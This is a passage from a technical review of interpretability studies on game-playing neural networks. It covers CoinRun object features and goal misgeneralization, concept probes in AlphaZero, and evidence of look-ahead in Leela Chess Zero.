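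### A coin feature in an agent that ignores coins

Hilton and colleagues edited features for hazards but not the one for coins. The omission matters because the coin is always at the far right in the standard game, so an agent that runs to the end wall collects it anyway. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin elsewhere, and their agents ran past it to the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues' published network did the same when the team tested it. Attribution maps for the value head of the team's own agent put large weight on the end wall and only occasionally on the coin.

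A feature can thus be correctly labeled "coin" even if the coin is not the agent's goal. The feature does contribute to the value estimate, but in training the coin also reliably indicated that the end of the level was near. Varying the coin's position removes that ambiguity. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with the coin placed at random in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

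### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, but its sprites and rules stay the same. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features for objects, while earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour patterns and later ones mixtures that were hard to decipher. They proposed that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of description, such as objects, if and only if its training varies enough at that level. A network can memorise a few layouts, but when trained on thousands it needs features that also work in new layouts. They do not expect variety always to be enough, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

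To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers who were not told the number of levels judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if it responded consistently to the same objects and its effect on the value made sense. The averages below are calculated from their published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
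|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features detected irrelevant background objects.

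The trend is large, but the measurement is rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could partly guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also can't separate the effects of diversity and generalisation, because they increased together.

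### Later tests and a possible counterexample

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained two networks to predict CoinRun's reward from pairs of successive frames, using about 900,000 transitions from a trained agent's play. The predictions were accurate, with a test error of 0.046 against 0.92 for always guessing the average, but the networks did not learn good features. Inputs built to maximise the predicted reward looked mostly like noise, and the networks gave random pixels average predictions of 7 to 71, although the game's maximum reward is 10. When Filan edited frames so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it, the predictions fell almost to zero.

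Filan also probed for the distance between agent and coin. With the coin in view, the best probe of one network had a squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the average and about 1.85 for an untrained network. The probe first averaged each channel over the whole image, which discards position, so it could fail even on a network with perfect detectors for both the agent and the coin. This weakens the evidence that the network lacks such detectors. These networks also never had to dodge a buzzsaw. The results still show that randomised layouts are not enough to produce a robust representation of the object that determines the reward, which counts against a strong reading of the hypothesis.

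Evidence from mazes fits the part about levels of abstraction better. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified Procgen maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on a black background, which is visible in the red and green colour channels but not the blue. The researchers then offered them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents with a preference split roughly evenly, though they had been trained identically except for the random seed. The mazes varied in training but the goal's colour did not, so nothing favoured one colour channel over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the preferences from the agents' choices and did not inspect the weights. Their result is still a reason not to generalise from one trained network to another, even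 when the training procedure is identical.

Object-level features appear in agents trained on Heist, a Procgen game of keys and locks, as well as in those trained on CoinRun. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes activations in Heist that mark the remaining targets and change as the agent collects them.

### Agents with random visual layers

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave Atari agents three convolutional layers with fixed random weights and trained only the later layers. Some of these agents reached expert play in Pong, which raises the question of how much some games require learned visual features. In the first trained layer, only 1 to 11 of the 64 units were active in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. Norton interpreted the number of active units as reflecting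 the game's complexity. Silencing the active units in Pong reduced play to the minimum score of −21, as expected, since the other units output almost nothing and so gave the policy almost no information about the screen.

Four months later Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew the interpretation. A unit dies when its output is zero on every screen, because it then receives no training signal. This happens more often when the layer's inputs have a large offset,

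offset = ‖mean input‖ / √(total variance of the inputs)

Most of a Pong screen never changes, so the mean is large and the variation between frames is small. The same is true of the random layers' outputs, which have a median offset of 27.5. Subtracting the average screen from every frame raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63, in the same game and with the same random layers. The number of live units therefore doesn't measure how many things an agent needs to represent.

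In Pong, the subtraction also removed most of the disadvantage of untrained, random visual layers. Without it, none of the Pong agents with random layers in this experiment reached a training score of 18 within 50 million steps. With it, they all did so within 5 million, about as fast as agents with trained visual layers on ordinary screens. In Breakout, agents with random layers stayed far behind those with trained ones, so learned features probably do matter there, though we can't tell from slower learning which features are missing.

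## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero and when they appear in training

A chess network receives the location of every piece as input, so it doesn't have to detect them in an image. Human players also use concepts that go beyond piece locations, such as an exposed king or a knight that no pawn can drive away. AlphaZero trained without human games, and its loss has no term for these concepts. In the 2022 journal version of their study, McGrath and colleagues tested whether its network still represents them and when they appear in training.

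### Turning a concept into a number

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "The player to move has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, a difference in pawns returns a whole number, and king safety returns a score on a continuous scale. Many of the concepts are terms from the handwritten evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

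They took positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. For each concept and each of the network's 20 blocks, they fitted a probe by solving

w* = argmin L(g(z_d), c(z₀)) + λ‖w‖₁

Here z₀ is the encoded position, z_d is the 16,384 activations after block d, and g(z_d) is the probe's prediction, which depends on its weights w. L is the average squared error. The last term, scaled by λ, sums the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For numerical concepts, g is a weighted sum plus a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The network's parameters stay fixed while the probe is fitted. AlphaZero trained for a million updates, and the researchers fitted new probes to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

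The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 positions held out from its training. The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. If a concept has a variance of 4 and the probe's average squared error is 1, r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions had the concept, and the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

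### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues show all the scores for one concept in a three-dimensional what–when–where plot, with the block on one axis, the training step on another and the score as the height. The edges at block 0 (the raw input) and step 0 (the untrained network) serve as controls. Probes for random labels score zero everywhere.

For many concepts the surface stays low until about 32,000 updates. From then on, the score climbs steeply over the early blocks and usually levels off by about block 10. Individual concepts depart from this pattern in informative ways:

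- **Mate threat** (could the opponent give checkmate in one move?). The score keeps rising through the whole network, so later blocks still add to what a linear probe can read.
- **Material**, Stockfish's count of the pieces' worth. After 100,000 updates, this becomes harder to read from the later blocks.
- **Threats**, Stockfish's score for attacks on pieces. The probe improves for part of training and then gets worse as AlphaZero grows stronger.

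The score can fall without the network losing anything. The network may have developed a better measure of threats than Stockfish's formula, or it may store the same measure in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The plateau after block 10 is also ambiguous, because the later blocks may be choosing a move or computing things that are not on the researchers' list.

The probes never reconstruct the more complex concepts perfectly. McGrath and colleagues looked at the most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function can ignore a pending capture. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so it helps if its network takes the capture into account. The researchers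 see this as a minimal form of look-ahead. As with mating threats, however, a queen under attack is also a feature of the current position.

### Which concepts predict the value output

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. The weights were fitted on 100,000 positions at each checkpoint, for three separate training runs.

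Their first version used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. After about 128,000 updates, these values settle near the conventional ones that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

The second version used six Stockfish terms, scaled so that their weights are comparable. No weight differs significantly from zero before training, and those for material and space are the first to differ, at 2,000 updates. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) become significant only after 8,000 updates. Their weights grow substantially from 32,000 onwards, when the probe scores for these concepts also jump. The sixth term, imbalance, adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces. It gets a small weight at 32,000 updates that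 soon returns to about zero. Probes can read imbalance from early blocks but not from the last one, which is consistent with the value head not using it directly.

This is still a correlation, since the concepts in the formula come from Stockfish's code, not from AlphaZero's activations, and a network that computes quite different quantities could produce values that correlate with them. The terms also overlap. A player who is ahead in material often has greater mobility too, so the regression has to split their shared contribution between two weights.

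Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's authors, found a similar order when he studied games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The network with 32,000 updates won all 100 games against the one with 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. The 64,000-update network won 79 games against the 32,000-update one, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the main difference was in judging king safety when the two sides had different material. By 128,000 updates, the network was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

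### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's opening play changes abruptly at about the same stage of training. For the first 25,000 updates, the policy head gives all 20 legal first moves roughly equal probability. Within about 30,000 more updates, it strongly favours advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Over the same period, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn move rises from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needs concepts such as material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with both changes following from a general improvement in play.

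AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while human first moves became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which is 4.32 bits when all 20 possible first moves are equally likely. The entropy of AlphaZero's policy fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began with the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top-level play was 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since the human records pool the choices of many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history follows one developing player from its first random moves.

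AlphaZero's opening preferences can differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main third moves that experts now consider about equally good. In two of four training runs, the policy gave one move a probability of at least 89%, and in the other two it gave the alternative at least 85%. A preference in one trained network may therefore be due to chance in that run.

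### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much individual chess concepts matter to play, using a later version of Stockfish that evaluates positions with a small neural network. They removed every position containing a given concept from the training data, retrained the network, and used games to measure how much strength it had lost. The concepts included being the only side with a queen, being the only side with a pair of bishops, and having exactly five pawns on dark squares, which they deliberately chose as a useless concept.

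Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They recommend using more complex probes and probing networks trained without the concept. Their result may not apply to AlphaZero, because Stockfish's network is shallow and they probed it after only two layers. Removing positions from training is also an imprecise test, since it removes everything else the network could have learned from them. But the AlphaZero study also relies on linear probes, so its scores should not serve as a ranking of the concepts' importance to the network.

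Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, intervened on AlphaZero itself. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles grouped by theme with 100 positions for each, and found a vector v for each theme. They then mixed the vector into the activations z of a late layer:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

The number α sets the size of the edit, and cross-validation gave β = 0.01. The edit let the policy solve more of the puzzles on the theme. The gain was largest for the vectors that best separated positions with the theme from positions without it. Directions associated with human themes can therefore influence AlphaZero's moves, though only removing them would show whether its normal play depends on them.

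### Human concepts in deeper layers

Some concepts decline in AlphaZero's later blocks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a much more general decline in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six themes from the Strategic Test Suite. In the early layers the better probes reached accuracies of up to 85%, but by layer 15 most were between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance.

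They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. The table gives the accuracy of the sparse-vector probe, the best of the three kinds, on three of the themes.

| Theme | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
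|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding, and describe the drop in accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20%. The drops in their own figures are smaller, between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across all six themes and three kinds of probe. They have at least two possible causes. The network may represent an outpost differently in an unfamiliar position, or the probe may have learned something that accompanies outposts in standard chess. Training the probe on Chess960 alone should in principle distinguish between these causes, but 240 positions are few for fitting a probe to 1,024 activations.

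The evidence for the decline with depth has a similar weakness. Two of the three probes read only the activations for the chosen move, so they would miss a concept that the network stores with the board squares. The third reads all 79 tokens, but even in standard chess it does worse than the other two, with accuracies of 57–67%. It could have nearly matched the simpler probes by relying on the move token, so its low scores probably reflect poor fitting. The study also reports no results for an untrained network or the raw input, the controls that make the AlphaZero plots interpretable.

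Other networks do not show a uniform decline. At AlphaZero's last layer before the policy and value heads, the vectors that Schut and colleagues fitted to the Strategic Test Suite ordered held-out positions correctly 92% of the time. This percentage is not directly comparable to the transformer study's, which uses a different measure, but it makes it unlikely that human themes generally vanish near the output. Pálsson and Björnsson also describe work on an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. The agent's final layers encode short-term endgame concepts, and its middle layers encode long-term ones. During training, concepts appeared in the agent's tree search before its network learned to encode them, as one might expect when the network learns by imitating the search.

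### Finding concepts without human labels

Testing a network for a list of human concepts cannot reveal concepts it has learned that people don't know. McGrath and colleagues began to look for these by factorising AlphaZero's activations, much as Hilton and colleagues did for CoinRun, but most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used the tree search rather than human concepts to supply the labels.

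They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since these are likely to involve ideas that the network learned late. From each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If a concept explains the preference, some direction in the activations should be stronger along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies

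v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the inferior line. Suppose there were only two activations, with values (3, 1) and (4, 1) along the preferred line and (1, 1) and (2, 3) along the other. The vector (1, 0) satisfies both inequalities, but (0, 1) fails the second. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Inferior lines that branch off at later moves add further constraints and rule out more accidental solutions. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as printed, so a useful solution needs some further condition, such as a minimum margin.)

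Many of the resulting vectors describe a single position or something players already know. Two filters remove most of them.

To test whether a concept is teachable, the researchers find new positions, called prototypes, that satisfy its vector's inequalities. The student is the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose top move matches the final network's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train the student to match the final network's policy on some prototypes and test it on the rest. They also train a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to measure how much improvement comes from a strong teacher alone. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of prototypes taught the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 updates of self-play would have.

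To test for novelty, the researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They extracted the main directions from each set of activations and compared how accurately the two sets of directions could reconstruct each concept vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions were more accurate regardless of how many directions were used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

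"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. At the last shared layer, activations from AlphaZero's games span more dimensions than those from human games (8,269 against 7,857), although the raw inputs span slightly fewer. But the candidate vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which biases the comparison towards those games. Reconstruction error is also not enough to establish that no player knows the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a discovered concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

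### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

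| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first sent it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better if Black's pawn has advanced, but is losing if it has not. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the long-term queen sacrifice it makes possible is not. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

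Together the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is statistically significant. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The reported standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with that pattern and average would have a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts.

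The lack of a control group is a larger problem, since all four players received the same treatment. Randomly dividing the puzzles between the phases guards against a systematic difference in difficulty, but with so few puzzles, chance differences could still be large. Players may also have learned to expect counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. Their experiment with student networks included a control that could be adapted for human players. A second group of grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines for random positions and then attempt the same final puzzles. If that group improved just as much, the gain would have come from exposure to AlphaZero's play rather than from the particular concepts.

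## How Leela Chess Zero represents future moves

The concept probes on AlphaZero mostly measured properties of the current position, so they could not show whether a chess network represents what will happen next. Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the 15-layer transformer with one activation vector per square. Its policy head scores a move from the vectors for the move's start and target squares, so the researchers guessed that the middle layers might also store future moves in the vectors for those moves' squares, and they searched there.

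### A knight sacrifice and its corrupted copy

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 and Black has to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens the h-file, and White's rook goes from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. A "move" in these studies is one player's turn, so the knight makes the first move, the pawn the second and the rook the third. These three moves form the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

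Leela receives only the puzzle's starting position. If it chooses the knight move because of the mate that follows, it should hold information about the rook's later move somewhere, perhaps at h4. The test compares the puzzle with a corrupted copy that differs at h6, where a piece would block the rook's check.

To find these changes, a program generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. It kept a candidate only if the change lowered Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% and lowered the move's log odds in a much weaker, 390,000-parameter network by no more than 0.2.

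Jenner and colleagues also used the weaker network to select the puzzles. From about 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess, they kept 22,500 in which the weaker network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. They also required the weaker network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was fairly forced.

### The square where the rook will land

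The researchers then patched activations from the corrupted copy into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. In this example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the middle layers, the largest effect is at h4, the square the rook will move to. In the last layers, it is at g6, where the policy head reads the score for the knight's move.

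The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target, averages 0.55.

Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6 and a fall of 0.55 divides them by 1.7. A move that started at 50% would drop to 13% in the first case and 37% in the second. One that started at 90% would drop to 58% or 84%. The comparison is demanding because 0.55 is already the average fall for the worst of about 61 squares.

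The target of Black's reply does not show a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. Alternatively, hiding the opponent's best defence may not make the first move look worse.

### Heads that connect the squares

Information at h4 must reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. When the researchers patched Leela's 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

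Setting this single weight to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. The result is very specific for a network with about 1.5 million attention weights. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the correct move usually had other support.

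Other heads connect squares according to how a type of piece moves. The researchers inspected attention patterns and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. A rook head, for example, mostly connects squares that a rook could travel between. Leela's designers supplied part of this geometry by listing in the input which squares some piece could reach from each square in one move, but the division by piece type emerged in training.

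Jenner and colleagues suspected that these piece-movement heads help work out the consequences of a future move. To test this in the example, they would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to d4, where the rook starts. Leela could still represent the rook's arrival but would have trouble computing what the rook attacks from h4. They ran this test on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking heads for other piece types in the same way, or blocking at a random square, had little effect. This result seems to reflect something closer to look-ahead than the L12H12 result does, because the heads that matter are those for a piece that has not yet reached the square.

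### Reading the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe with the same form as an attention weight:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀUᵀV h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, h_y is the vector for square y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe takes t₁ from Leela's own choice of move. It scores every square y by combining h_y with the vector for t₁, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece starts from.

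This probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12 of Leela, on puzzles held out from training. Its accuracy on an untrained copy was 15%. Accuracy as high as 92% is possible only because the researchers chose puzzles in which Black has just one reasonable reply. If Black had several, no probe could reliably predict which follow-up White would need.

### What the choice of puzzles does to the result

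The study left out puzzles that Leela failed to solve because Leela may represent a wrong continuation in those cases, and there are too many possible wrong continuations to search for. But without those puzzles, the study cannot show whether look-ahead distinguishes Leela's successes from its failures.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and this is usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece there. When the two squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker, and the result for L12H12 reverses, with zeroing the single weight having less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head's link from the third move to the first therefore seems to occur mainly in sacrifices.

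In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each digit in a label stands for a target square, so "112" means that the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Head L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles. In 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head has little effect. Head L12H17 is more important in some longer lines that do not end in mate. Leela thus appears to have several partly specialised mechanisms.

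They seem to work at more than one distance. In 11223 puzzles, where two captures in a row precede a fifth move to a new square, patching the fifth move's target has a strong effect. In 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, the same patch has almost no effect. Cruz found a similar contrast for third and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of learning a separate rule for each distance.

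The claim that Leela looks up to seven moves ahead is based on a count of both players' moves, starting with the one about to be made, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth. A probe can read the seventh move's target square less accurately than those of nearer moves, though still better than from an untrained network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the look-ahead and acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

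### The pattern-matching objection

Sceptics argue that Leela has learned patterns that span several moves. One such pattern might be that a knight can reach g6, a pawn must take it, and a rook can then reach h4 with the file clear. To recognise this pattern, the network has to check h4 and h6 and combine the results at g6. Patching h4 would disrupt the recognition, some attention head would have to connect h4 to g6, and a probe could recover the rook's move. All three lines of evidence would therefore look the same if Leela were only recognising a pattern.

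The two accounts imply different results in unfamiliar positions, because a general procedure would still work where no stored pattern applies. One test used 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. Longer mates were no harder for it than short ones, although each extra move gives a calculating player another chance to go wrong. In the mates where Leela chose the right first move, its value head put White's chance of winning at only about 40%, whereas a network that had found the mate should give an estimate near 100%.

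This is a fair reason to doubt that look-ahead accounts for most of Leela's strength, but it is weaker evidence about the puzzles in the original study. In a very hard problem, the right first move may look natural, and Leela can rank it first without having found the win. The filter used by Jenner and colleagues removes many such cases because the weaker network would also choose a natural-looking move. When they repeated their interventions with the value head, patching the third move's target square also lowered the estimated chance of winning, so Leela's evaluation of these puzzles depends on information about the follow-up.

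The dispute is partly about what "look-ahead" means. If it means that a representation of future moves helps determine the present one, a pattern that includes the rook's mate on h4 may qualify. The objection does apply to the idea of a general algorithm that can play any position forward, which nobody has extracted from Leela.

### Puzzles solved in the middle layers and lost at the output

Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong, using the logit lens to read a policy from every layer. Leela rescales its activations after every sublayer, so they deleted the later layers' contributions but kept the rescaling, which puts the activations in the form that the policy head takes as input.

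The resulting policies approach the final answer unevenly. Playing strength rises quickly at first, then hardly changes between layer 5 (a rating of 993) and layer 10 (1,082). It reaches only 1,670 at layer 13, and the last layer adds about 600 points. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers favor captures, layer 9 favors checks, layer 12 favors a quiet rook move, and only the final output favors the correct knight sacrifice.

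In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles forgotten. They applied difficulty filters similar to those of the original study, and also required Leela to assign more than half its probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The table tracks one of the forgotten puzzles, in which Black wins by sacrificing a rook.

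| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 (wins) | 71.7% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention sublayer, so only the final feed-forward sublayer can displace it. The value head, applied to the positions after each move, rates the correct move above Leela's choice in 97.0% of cases.

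However, a correct move in the middle layers does not necessarily result from look-ahead. The rook sacrifice already ranks first at layer 4, well before L12H12 operates. In another puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate has a probability of 62.9% after the first layer. Early layers tend to favor captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions are captures, so some of them may rank first simply because they are captures.

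Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 again reduced the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The look-ahead mechanism is therefore active in these positions too.

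Whether look-ahead produced the solution is harder to establish. The researchers tested this on the forgotten puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the penultimate layer. Cutting the L12H12 link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the move still ranked first, either because other heads carried the same information or because simpler features of the position favoured it.

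Experiments on solved puzzles showed that information about future moves influences Leela's choice. But the same information is also present and influential in thousands of puzzles that Leela fails, so it is not enough to predict which move Leela will play. We also need to know what competes with it in the last layers.

### A late shift to safer play

The forgotten solutions have a common character. Sacrifices make up 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how each layer's policy weighs safety, using the king-safety and threat terms from Stockfish 8. For a concept c, the preference at layer ℓ is

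Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m and Δc_m is the change in the concept's score that the move causes. If a policy gives 70% to a move that improves its own king's safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, the preference is 14 − 3 = 11. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

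Incorrect training targets do not appear to explain the shift. The policy head learns to match a tree search rather than to solve puzzles, but when the researchers ran the training procedure's search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that works well elsewhere. The last layer still improves play overall, raising the rating by 600 points.

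To test whether the preference causes the failures, they steered the network against it:

h′ = h + α · s · g/‖g‖

The vector g is the average direction, computed on positions from ordinary play, in which a layer's activations h would have to move to raise the final policy's preference for a concept. The number s is the typical length of h. The best result came from reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13 with α = −0.5, which shifts the activations by half their typical length. This change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Random vectors did much worse.

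This makes a preference for safety a plausible cause, but the push does more than recover solutions the network had already found. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which no layer had ranked the correct move first. Puzzles reward sacrifices and forcing moves, so a more aggressive network should do better on them even if it has not computed the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the puzzles. They also found that steering along several other concepts worked better than steering along the random vectors, though by a smaller margin.

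A direction for a related concept is a stricter control than a random direction. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used this kind of control in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. Patching along a direction for pinned pieces changed the network's value output, but two controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, limited what could be concluded about behaviour. For Leela, a useful placebo would be a direction for a general preference for captures and checks. If it recovered as many forgotten puzzles as the safety directions do, safety would be too narrow an explanation.

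### The same weights at different playing strengths

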